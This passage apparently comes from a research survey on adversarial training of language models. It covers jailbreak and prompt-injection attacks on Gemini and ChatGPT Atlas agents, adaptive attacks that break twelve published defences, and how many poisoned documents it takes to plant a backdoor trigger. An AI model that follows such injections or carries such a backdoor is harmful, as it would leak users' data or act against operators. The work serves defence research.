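Developers can still try to make pretraining safer in other ways, such as tagging harmful text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) varied when such measures began and tested the resulting models against GCG attacks. Starting 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining made the models more resistant when they generated answers with a procedure called SafeBeam. With ordinary generation, the timing made no noticeable difference.

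### Fine-tuning and the effect of scale

In fine-tuning, an attack-and-retrain loop needs only hundreds or thousands of examples per round, so researchers can repeat it on many models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia, a family of ten research models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and with Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion. They turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam or checking whether two passwords match, because a wrong label is easier to score than a harmful answer. Their three attacks, GCG, random tokens and BEAST, all add tokens to the end of the input. BEAST builds the addition one token at a time and keeps the most promising candidates.

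Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attacks. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

In each round of adversarial training in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. According to the appendix, at most 800 of the 1,000 were attacked examples, and the sampling favoured recent ones and ones the model still got wrong. The researchers increased the attack from 8 to 64 GCG iterations over the course of training, because a model soon learns to withstand an attack of fixed strength.

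On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or rose. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each round requires more.

Adversarial training also protected the models against some other attacks. Training against GCG protected them against the weaker BEAST attack, but training against random tokens gave much less protection against GCG. When the attacker inserted tokens 90% of the way through the prompt instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. No model reliably withstood tokens inserted at the start.

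To see whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra computation, Howe and colleagues calculated how much an attacker must spend per input, A, to succeed 2% of the time against a model on which the defender has spent D. On logarithmic axes the relationship is close to a straight line:

A ∝ Dˢ, with s < 1

If s were 0.5 (an invented value), a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. At every model size studied, attacks therefore succeed more often when both sides double their compute, and the slope is even worse for the defender when the attack is new. The slope describes how each side's compute grows, but not which side uses more in total, because the attacker needs compute again for every input while the defender needs it once per model.

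The line also moves in the defender's favour as models get larger, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually have the advantage if this continues. That extrapolates a long way from spam filters and similar classifiers, and it depends on GCG as the inner attack. They acknowledge that a more efficient search inside the model might improve the defender's slope.

### What later training does to robustness

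Developers usually keep training a model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, June 2026) compared four versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The stages were, in order, pretraining, SFT, preference learning by direct preference optimisation (DPO), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores the model's outputs. None of these stages is an attack-and-retrain loop, so the comparison shows how ordinary training affects any robustness a model already has.

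Most evaluations give an attacker a fixed number of attempts and report how many succeed. That treats a step of GCG and a ready-made template as equally expensive. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead counted floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic a computer performs. A forward pass through a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations, which gives these costs for one step of each attack:

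- Templates: 2 · N · L(answer) + 2 · N(judge) · L(judge)
- PAIR: the template cost + 2 · N(attacker) · L(attacker)
- GCG: the template cost + 131 · 2 · N · L(prompt)

The template attack, JailBroken, picks at random from eight disguises, such as role play or an encoded request. For every attack, the researchers recorded the share of harmful requests that had succeeded by each step, up to ten, and the average computation spent by then. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-compute curve. The main summary measure, C@0.5, is the average computation spent per request by the time half the requests have succeeded. Another, average efficiency, measures how much risk the attacker gains per unit of computation.

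They repeated each attack with ten random seeds and used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge the answers. The table shows C@0.5, in trillions of operations, for the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

| Tulu 3 version | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| SFT | not reached (34%) | not reached (40%) | 52 (51%) |
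| DPO | 483 (58%) | 89 (74%) | 37 (73%) |
| RLVR | 494 (58%) | 83 (78%) | 27 (88%) |

The supervised version was the most robust against all three attacks, and the version that users would normally receive was much easier to break with templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues interpret the GCG results as showing that the RLVR version is notably harder to attack than the DPO version, but the confidence intervals overlap, so there may be no difference.

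The paper's absolute compute figures need caution, because its own formula and token counts put one call to the judge at about 32 trillion operations, more than the 9 trillion it lists for the whole template attack on the base model. Comparisons between versions are probably more reliable. Under the same formula, the judge also accounts for most of the compute in a template attack, although a real attacker could read the answer instead of using a judge.

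Results from one model family show that later training can reduce robustness, but not that it usually does. The developers of Tulu 3 had also noticed a decline in safety after the same two stages. The study repeated the attacks with ten seeds but did not repeat the training, so each stage is represented by a single training run at one model size. HarmBench gave the same overall pattern, but it is only partly a second test because some JailbreakBench requests come from it. GCG was run for ten steps, which is very short for that attack. The study also did not measure refusals of harmless requests, so the supervised version might simply have refused more of everything.

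Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest two causes but tested neither. DPO may fit too closely to preference data that contains few attacks, and RLVR's pass-or-fail rewards may do little to maintain appropriate refusals. A developer could test these explanations by adding attacked prompts to the preference data and rerunning DPO and RLVR.

A second comparison, closer to adversarial training, involves Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, which was trained with reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts in natural language. On JailbreakBench, PAIR's success rate was 96% against the ordinary Qwen3-4B and 74% against SafeRL. The template attack's rate barely changed (83% and 84%), while GCG's rose from 28% to 63%. The researchers attribute this to the training prompts, which looked nothing like GCG's strings. Protection also varied by subject. With the template attack, the computation needed to reach 50% risk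 varied about threefold across JailbreakBench's categories and fivefold across HarmBench's.

Model size mattered mainly for compute-heavy attacks. Moving from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to the 7-billion-parameter one raised GCG's C@0.5 about twentyfold on JailbreakBench, but raised the template attack's less than threefold. Part of GCG's increase comes from the extra arithmetic each step takes on a larger model, but its success rate also fell, from 98% to 67%. An attacker can save some of that compute by optimising strings on a small model and trying them on a large one, which worked for 6% of JailbreakBench requests and 15% of HarmBench requests against Qwen3-8B.

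Training on harmless material can also weaken safety. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that became more willing to answer harmful requests after training on ordinary reasoning problems. Adding a small amount of safety-related reasoning data largely restored their refusals of plain harmful requests, but it worked less well on WildJailbreak, a collection of nearly 5,000 jailbreak tactics. Using the full safety dataset gave similar results, so more plain requests evidently did not help much. This suggests that the repair data should include attacks.

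Another approach is to make safety training last. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) presents NEST, a method intended to preserve safe behaviour through later harmless fine-tuning. NEST models also gave less harmful answers than the baseline under two kinds of attack, but the test used only one fixed opening for the model's answer and five jailbreak prompts. A developer who uses adversarial training should repeat the attacks after every later stage, because a result from an earlier version may no longer apply.

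### The loops at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The most detailed company account of such a loop is Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which covers Gemini as an agent that reads a user's email and can call other software. In the main test, an attacker uses a prompt injection to try to make Gemini send them the user's passport number. The attacker doesn't know the number or the user's exact request, so one injection has to work across many conversations. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash, the team could produce a highly successful injection for less than $10.

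They built the training data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps:

1. They created varied conversations involving different tools, user requests and invented private information.
2. They ran three automated attacks, then used the successful injections as starting points to generate many thousands more.
3. They gave the model an explicit warning about private information, collected its answers to the same attacks, and kept those in which it ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.

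The model then learned to give these answers without the warning. This is close to the self-distillation described earlier, where a student model learns from the responses of a teacher model that has extra instructions. The company also used reinforcement learning on attacks, a method that doesn't need prewritten answers. It included email functions in the training set and held back calendar functions for testing.

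The next table gives the success rates of new attacks, which the team optimised separately against each model. TAP and Actor Critic generate injections in natural language, while Beam Search looks for strings of tokens that need not make sense.

| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
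| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from about 89% to 42%. Nearly all of the protection against Beam Search carried over to the calendar, but TAP still succeeded there almost every time. On 1,799 prompts containing older attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, the success rate dropped from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had run only this test.

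These figures all come from Google and compare two generations of Gemini. Google did not report results for a Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial data, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of that data from the effects of the other changes. Shi and colleagues think the newer model's greater general ability probably made the natural-language attacks more effective. If so, the table understates what the training achieved.

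They also conclude that adversarial training need not make a model less useful, citing Gemini 2.5's strong score on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbot answers. The score is reasonable evidence of general quality, but it gives little indication of whether an email agent now ignores legitimate instructions in a message, which would be the counterpart of the needless refusals found in jailbreak research.

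Adding the explicit warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success rate on the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the rate was already only 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in that case came from the warning. The warning might also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a loop with a more elaborate attacker. ChatGPT Atlas is a browser with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections against this agent. The attacking model can send a draft to a simulator, which returns the agent's reasoning and actions, and can revise the draft several times before submitting it. OpenAI hopes that access to this reasoning, which outsiders can't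 see, will help it find attacks before they do.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because an attack's success may depend on a long chain of actions. It says its attacker can lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, an email planted in the user's inbox caused the agent to send a resignation letter instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks that were succeeding and released the new version to all Atlas users in December 2025.

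OpenAI published no success rates from before or after the update. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections. The account is good evidence that OpenAI runs the loop, but it doesn't show how much the loop helps. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will never be fully solved, and Fortune (2025) reports a similar warning about all AI-powered browsers from Brave, a rival browser company.

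Finding few new attacks wouldn't be conclusive, because the search may be too weak. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the same problem for jailbreaks in general.

### Rapid response after release

Adversarial training before release depends on attacks the developer can find or imagine. In rapid response, the developer also waits for a new jailbreak to appear, then updates the defence before it spreads. It typically works like this:

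1. A user report or a monitoring system brings a successful jailbreak to the developer's attention.
2. A language model writes many variants of it, keeping the tactic but changing the wording and the harmful request.
3. The developer trains a defence on these variants, together with harmless prompts so that it does not block too much.
4. The developer tests the defence on variants it has not seen and releases the update.

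Developers can train either the model itself or a separate classifier that screens its inputs. Updating a small classifier takes much less computation and doesn't affect the main model's other abilities, although the classifier can still block harmless requests. A defence trained on one example of an attack may learn only its wording, so developers also generate variants to train on. If someone disguises a harmful request as fiction, for instance, the developer wants to catch the same trick with other characters and requests, without blocking all fiction.

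OpenAI uses the phrase "rapid response loop" more broadly. It mostly describes responding to attacks that its own system finds, but says it can also feed techniques seen in real attacks into the same process and imitate them. Besides retraining the agent, OpenAI may change the monitoring, the model's safety instructions, or the surrounding software.

Rapid response can't help the first victims or stop a jailbreak that its users keep to themselves. It also gives outsiders some influence over the training data, since they write the attacks that the developer copies. It suits jailbreaks that many people share and reuse, because stopping the later attempts prevents most of the harm. An update can't undo the harm when one successful attack is enough, as when an agent has already sent a passport number to a stranger.

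## How adversarially trained models fare against stronger attackers

After adversarial training, developers often test the model on a stored set of attacks. This is quick and gives every version of the model the same test, but it is a poor guide to what an adaptive attacker could do. The stored attacks were chosen because they worked on an earlier model, and the new model may have been trained on them or on similar ones. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5, for example, withstood older prompt injections far better than new ones optimised against it.

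A stored set also measures an average success rate, but an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a chance of 1 - 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better because they learn from each failure what to change.

In an adaptive evaluation, testers attack the defence with a large budget and can redesign the attack as they go. Even if they fail, the defence may be weak, because other attackers might have succeeded.

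### The record with image classifiers

In "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke a series of recently published defences for image classifiers. Many of these defences made the network's gradients useless to an attacker, for instance by adding a processing step that gradients cannot pass through. Standard attacks such as PGD then failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. Athalye and colleagues found them by substituting a usable approximation for the missing gradient. Madry's adversarial training held up much better than these defences.

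RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by how well they withstand attacks. Its best-known table uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with the usual limit of 8/255 on changes to each pixel. Every model faces AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks, and the site lowers a model's score if anyone finds an attack that works better. On 2 April 2026, the leading model classified 93.7% of unaltered pictures correctly and 73.7% under attack. It dates from 2024, and its developers trained it on an extra 300 million synthetic images. Madry's 2018 model scores 44.0% under attack, and an ordinary network scores zero. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best score under attack was 42.7%.

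Adversarial training has made lasting progress on images, but changes that are hard to see still cause the best model to misclassify a fifth of the pictures. Rando and colleagues call defending against such changes a "toy" problem and note that it remains largely unsolved.

The leaderboard also shows why one standard attack isn't enough to test a defence. The defence MeanSparse would lead the CIFAR-10 table with 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack using the gradient approximation from 2018 reduced that to 73.1%. Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, scored 18.5% under AutoAttack and 7.4% after the attackers restarted their search more times. Several other published defences score below 2%.

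### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The team used four families of attack, all built on the same loop of proposing attacks, scoring the results, selecting the promising attempts, and using them to improve the next proposals. The gradient attack was GCG, which they tried on only one defence because they consider gradient methods unreliable on text. For the reinforcement-learning attack, they used a language model without safety training and gave it the method section of the paper describing the defence. In each session, the attacker wrote an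 attack, received the defended model's reply and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. The team ran 32 sessions for each test case and updated the attacker's weights to favour attacks that scored well.

In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts while another model rated them from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries to the target. The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool use, then revise their injections.

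The table shows the automated results. Where the defence works with any model, the figure is for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | separates trusted text from outside material with markers | search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after outside material | search | 95% |
| RPO | adds an optimised safety prompt | reinforcement learning | 98% |
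| Circuit breakers | training | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | training | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | training | search | 96% |
| Protect AI | detector | search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | detector | search | 94% |
| PIGuard | detector | search | 71% |
| Model Armor | detector | search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the input distracts a model from a secret task | reinforcement learning | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
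| MELON | reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | search | 89% |

Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents work with email, calendars and similar tools, but they had used only the benchmark's fixed attacks. The team tested whether injections could make a model using StruQ print a chosen phrase, and they succeeded in every case. The successful attacks often imitated instructions from the system's operator. Circuit breakers failed for every request in HarmBench.

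The attack on Data Sentinel shows that a short test can make a defence look stronger than it is. At first the defence rejected almost everything, and the attacker's scores were all low. Partway through training, the attacker found a few prompts that partly worked, and its scores then rose quickly.

Automated attackers can also exploit the way their attacks are scored. Against StruQ, the attacker learned that repeating a phrase many times makes a model likely to echo it, which raised the score without revealing anything about the defence. The score used against circuit breakers depended partly on an automatic harm classifier, which the attacker could have learned to fool. Nasr and colleagues say they checked all the attacks by hand to rule this out.

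As a group, people still did better than the search. On 29 combinations of task, defence and model, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. But this compares a single run of the search with many people, only three of whom attempted all 29. The best of those three succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

These results can't be used to rank the defences, because the team chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each one and mostly used the original developers' benchmarks. They also left out one kind of defence, in which an agent commits to a plan before reading any outside material. An injection can't change a plan that already exists, so most of the attacks would have failed automatically. However, such agents can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what they read.

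### Does training inside the loop hold up better?

The three trained defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* all used attacks prepared beforehand. Nasr and colleagues compare them with early image defences that failed for the same reason. They write that only adversarial training that optimises attacks during training has given meaningful robustness, and that this holds "for the space of attacks used during optimization". Their results therefore do not show whether such training would protect language models better than the three defences did.

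Data Sentinel gives some reason to doubt that adversarial training holds up against stronger attackers. Its developers trained the detector with a min-max objective to resist adaptive injections, but a reinforcement-learning attacker got past it by redefining the user's task. A model asked to judge whether a text was positive or negative would instead judge whether it was spam, without obviously departing from its instructions. One example doesn't settle the matter, especially since Data Sentinel is a detector separate from the model, but it shows how an attack can fall outside the range that the inner attack searched during training.

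Google had trained Gemini 2.5 on optimised injections. With no added defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro still followed an injection in every AgentDojo scenario the search attempted, after a median of 13 queries, whereas the benchmark's fixed attack had succeeded 30% of the time. Some of the scenarios probably differed a good deal from Google's training examples, so this again tests how far the protection carries over to unfamiliar scenarios.

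Hu and colleagues provide the widest recent comparison of how well training methods with an inner attack resist jailbreaks. GCG rarely broke the versions of Llama-3-8B trained with CAT, LAT and MixAT, but inpainting, the diffusion-model attack, succeeded against them for 77% to 94% of harmful requests. Inpainting needs no gradients from the model under attack, so an attacker could break these models without studying their weaknesses in detail. Circuit breakers, which have no inner attack, did about as badly against inpainting (92%).

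The comparison isn't neutral, because Hu and colleagues were promoting DAT, which trains on the same kind of prompts. Akhondzadeh and colleagues later found DAT less robust than first reported, but they were also presenting a competing method, which no outside group appears to have tested.

Many evaluations still use only the attacks that the training was designed for. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a cheaper form of latent adversarial training and tests it mainly against strings added to the end of the input, the setting the method assumes. Even within that setting, the choice of attack makes a large difference. In one comparison of classifiers, random tokens fooled a model trained with R2D2 8% of the time, and GCG fooled it 58% of the time. For a model trained with CAT, the figures were 1% and 8%.

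*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) reports more encouraging results for CAD, a detector that looks for malicious instructions in material that an agent reads. CAD did clearly worse under adaptive attacks than under fixed ones. After adversarial training, adaptive attackers succeeded less than 10% of the time on AgentDojo, and the agent lost little of its usefulness. The training attacks were simple paraphrases written by a language model, yet the detector also resisted much stronger attacks that were absent from its training.

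If that result holds up, developers may not always need a powerful inner attack. So far, only the method's own developers have reported it, and their main comparison used GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, as the agent. The results also varied considerably between groups of AgentDojo tasks. Nasr and colleagues broke several detectors whose developers had reported good results, so a test by an independent team would be particularly useful.

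Attacks that develop over several messages are a further problem. In Crescendo, for example, the user begins with harmless questions and gradually leads the model towards a harmful answer. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues examined models' internal activations during these conversations and found that the models often represented their answers as more benign than harmful, especially as the conversation grew longer. This helps explain why circuit breakers, which depend on harmful answers producing recognisable activations, generally fail against multi-turn attacks.

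The same weakness may affect CAT, LAT and DAT, whose inner attacks start from a single request. A developer could include long conversations in the training data, but the number of possible conversations grows with every message.

People are often good at finding such attacks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) is an early study of human attackers who used several turns, and Rando and colleagues cite such work in arguing that manual attacks still find worse failures than automated ones. Automated single-turn attacks have low success rates against DAT, the target-free method and ASD, which is a real improvement. But nobody appears to have published an independent test of these defenses against skilled people or multi-turn attacks, so how they would fare is unknown.

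### What a higher cost to the attacker is worth

A defence that makes each successful attack take longer is useful even if it does not stop every determined attacker, because some attackers will give up and others will leave more evidence behind.

The results for Meta SecAlign partly support this argument. Meta made the model by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, which Nasr and colleagues also tested. The search succeeded in 100% of scenarios on Llama and 96% on Meta SecAlign, but the median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37. The fine-tuned model also completed more of its ordinary AgentDojo tasks, 73% compared with 57%. So the training slowed the attacks but didn't prevent them, apparently without making the agent less useful.

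The 23 extra queries matter more when the operator can see them. Suppose the operator notices 5% of attempts (an invented figure) and blocks the attacker at the first one noticed. The chance of making 14 attempts unnoticed is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%, but the chance of making 37 is only about 15%. However, someone who has downloaded the model, or who can practise on a hosted one through their own account, may make every failed attempt out of the victim's sight. The extra queries then add only a little computing time.

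Human attackers sometimes slowed down much more when MELON was in place. On one task in the competition, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning succeeded without MELON, compared with 0.4% with it. For GPT-5 with a low reasoning setting, the rate on the same task rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%. Participants differed in skill and effort and were not randomly assigned to conditions, so these rates are only a rough guide to how hard an attack is.

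Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large amount of computing power to test whether the defences could be broken at all, and left the question of how little would suffice to later work. They accept that security can rest on computational difficulty, as it does in cryptography, where breaking a system would take more computation than anyone has available. But they argue that a defence does not offer that kind of security if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

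That is a good answer to a developer who claims that a model is secure, but a weaker one to a developer who claims only that it is safer than before. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that detectors are worth using against unsophisticated attackers. The two positions are compatible if the developer reports how much effort an attack takes as well as how often it succeeds. Ehghaghi and colleagues' measure of computation per successful attack is one way to do this.

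The benefit of making attacks harder also depends on how often the attacker has to repeat the work. Even a small increase in difficulty may add a lot of work for someone who wants to defraud thousands of people with a different message for each. The extra work is needed only once if a single injection works on every user, or if attackers can copy a jailbreak from a website.

Putting PIGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the search's success rate from 100% of scenarios to 71% and raised the median number of queries it needed from 13 to 46. But the agent then completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Many operators would find that loss unacceptable for a defence that still fails most of the time. Meta SecAlign gave less protection, but it is easier to justify because it did not make the agent less useful.

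### What success rates leave out

Even a careful adaptive evaluation records only whether each attack worked. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, that this hides important differences. An attack may succeed once and fail when repeated, and two attacks with the same success rate may exploit different weaknesses that need different repairs.

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, because it assigns probabilities to possible next tokens and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that, after a harmful request, a model has a 70% chance of opening with a refusal and a 30% chance of opening with "Sure", and that 80% of the answers beginning with "Sure" are harmful. If answers that open with a refusal are always safe, 24% of all answers are harmful. A tester who uses greedy decoding,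 which always takes the most likely token, sees only the refusal and records an attack success rate of zero.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, try to measure this hidden risk. They define the harmful reachability of a prompt x as

H(x) = Σ p(y | x)

where the sum runs over every harmful continuation y up to a fixed length. There are far too many continuations to check, so they build a tree of the most likely ones. At each step they keep the most likely tokens until these cover 99% of the probability, but never more than two. After eight tokens the tree has at most 2⁸ = 256 endings. Another language model labels each ending as harmful or safe, and the researchers add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. Discarded branches add nothing to the total, so if the labels are right, the result is a lower bound on the harmful probability at that length.

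For an attacker who can try several prompts, they take the highest value found so far:

GAS(q) = max H(x) over the prompts tried within q queries

The researchers measured generative-attack susceptibility (GAS) on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, first as written and then in 18 ready-made jailbreak templates.

| Model | Success, plain request, greedy decoding | GAS, plain request | Success, any of 18 templates | GAS, 18 templates |
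|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

On plain requests, all four models look equally safe by success rate, but Mistral's harmful reachability is about a hundred times Llama's, which could make a large difference in practice. If a request has a 0.211 chance of drawing a harmful answer, someone who asks ten times has about a 91% chance of getting at least one. At 0.002, the chance is about 2%. With the templates, three of the models look equally bad by success rate, but GAS still separates Mistral from the two Qwen models.

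Kapoor and colleagues checked whether reachability predicts the answers models actually give. For 30 requests in each of the 18 templates, they sampled 100 answers per prompt and had a different model judge them. Prompts with higher reachability tended to draw more harmful answers, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 on the four models. Choosing the template with the highest reachability for each request succeeded 2.6 to 7.4 times as often as choosing one at random.

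They also used reachability to guide TAP, the attack that develops several lines of natural-language prompts at once. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP guided by an ordinary judge succeeded in 57% of runs, and at least one of the two versions, judge-guided or reachability-guided, succeeded in 78%. Some of that improvement may come from running two searches instead of one, but each version found jailbreaks that the other missed, which would be useful to a developer who wants more varied attacks to train on.

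The main weakness is the eight-token limit. Eight tokens are rarely enough for dangerous instructions, so the measure probably reflects how likely a model is to start complying more than how harmful its full answer would be. The method also requires the model's token probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

Kapoor and colleagues tested ordinary instruction-tuned models. On adversarially trained models, the measure could show whether training had removed harmful continuations or had only made a refusal the most likely opening. The tree would need to extend beyond eight tokens, because at that length a circuit-breaker model that begins to comply and then produces nonsense might count as harmful, as might an ASD model that recovers a sentence later.

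## How many poisoned examples an attack needs, and whether later training removes them

Unlike someone who writes jailbreaks, an attacker who poisons training data has to insert enough examples for the model to learn the behaviour the attacker wants. That behaviour then has to survive the developer's later training.

### How a simple backdoor forms

Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model little reason to unlearn what poisoned text has taught it about the trigger. A model with only two weights, b and w, shows the effect. It chooses between a normal answer and the attacker's response, and the probability of the attacker's response is

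p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w·t))

where t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Each training example changes the weights as follows, with η for the step size and a target of 1 for poisoned examples and 0 for clean ones:

change in b = η · (target − p)

change in w = η · (target − p) · t

A clean example has t = 0, so it lowers b and does not change w. A poisoned example raises w. Suppose that clean text holds b at −5, w starts at 0 and η is 0.1 (all invented values). After about 60 poisoned examples, the model gives the attacker's response to half of the prompts with the trigger, and after about 270 it does so for 95% of them. Without the trigger, the probability of that response stays at 0.7%. These counts would not depend on the number of clean examples.

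The toy model suggests that the number of poisoned examples should matter more than their share of the training data, but only experiments can show whether this holds in real networks. In a real network, the weights that store a backdoor also serve other purposes, so training on clean text changes them and can weaken the backdoor. Larger networks may also learn more from each example.

### 250 documents in pretraining

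Earlier studies usually gave the attacker a fixed share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computation efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of data. They tested each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

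Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever it sees the trigger. The researchers tested this by comparing the model's continuations of 300 passages with and without the trigger. They measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is to a language model, and regarded a rise of more than 50 as a clear sign of gibberish. By the end of training, 250 poisoned documents had raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed at every size with 100 documents.

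The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used for the largest. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest dataset would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 such documents, which is roughly 620 times as many.

Dilution by clean data therefore made little difference over a twentyfold range. Model size and data grew together in the main comparison, so larger models' faster learning might have offset some of the dilution. But the attack worked about equally well in the runs with half and double the data, where model size was held fixed, which is evidence against a large effect.

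Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour, in which the trigger makes the model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia-6.9B from a checkpoint halfway through its original run, and mixed in poisoned examples at rates between 0.1% and 5%. Among models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples, the attack succeeded about equally often whatever the poisoning rate.

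The number of poisoned examples needed does, however, depend on how they are distributed across training batches. Models needed more of them when they made up half of a batch than when they made up a tenth. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. Each training step averages over a whole batch, so a hundred poisoned examples produce one step if they share a batch and a hundred steps if each is in a different batch. An attacker's documents on the open web would normally end up in different batches, because developers shuffle their training data.

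These experiments differ greatly from the training of a commercial chatbot. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on a larger one. The highest ratio of training data to model size in the study was 40 tokens per parameter, and developers often use far more. Producing gibberish and switching languages are also easy behaviours to learn, and the researchers measured both in models that had not yet been trained as assistants.

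### Fine-tuning data

The count also dominated in fine-tuning, with a more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained the trigger. For every poisoned example they included a harmful request without the trigger and a refusal, which taught the model to tell the two apart. Raising the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned ones required. They summarised the results in a fitted formula, where n is the size of the dataset and k the poison count:

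attack success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86ᵏ)

According to this formula, the attack reaches 80% with about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. These numbers are only rough estimates. With a similar formula for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the language switch should reach 80% with 32 to 37 examples, but in the experiments it took between 50 and 90.

The developer's training settings also affect how many poisoned examples an attack needs. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) by a factor of 16 raised the number from 20 to 90. The order of the training examples matters too. When all the poisoned examples came at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero.

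### What clean training removes

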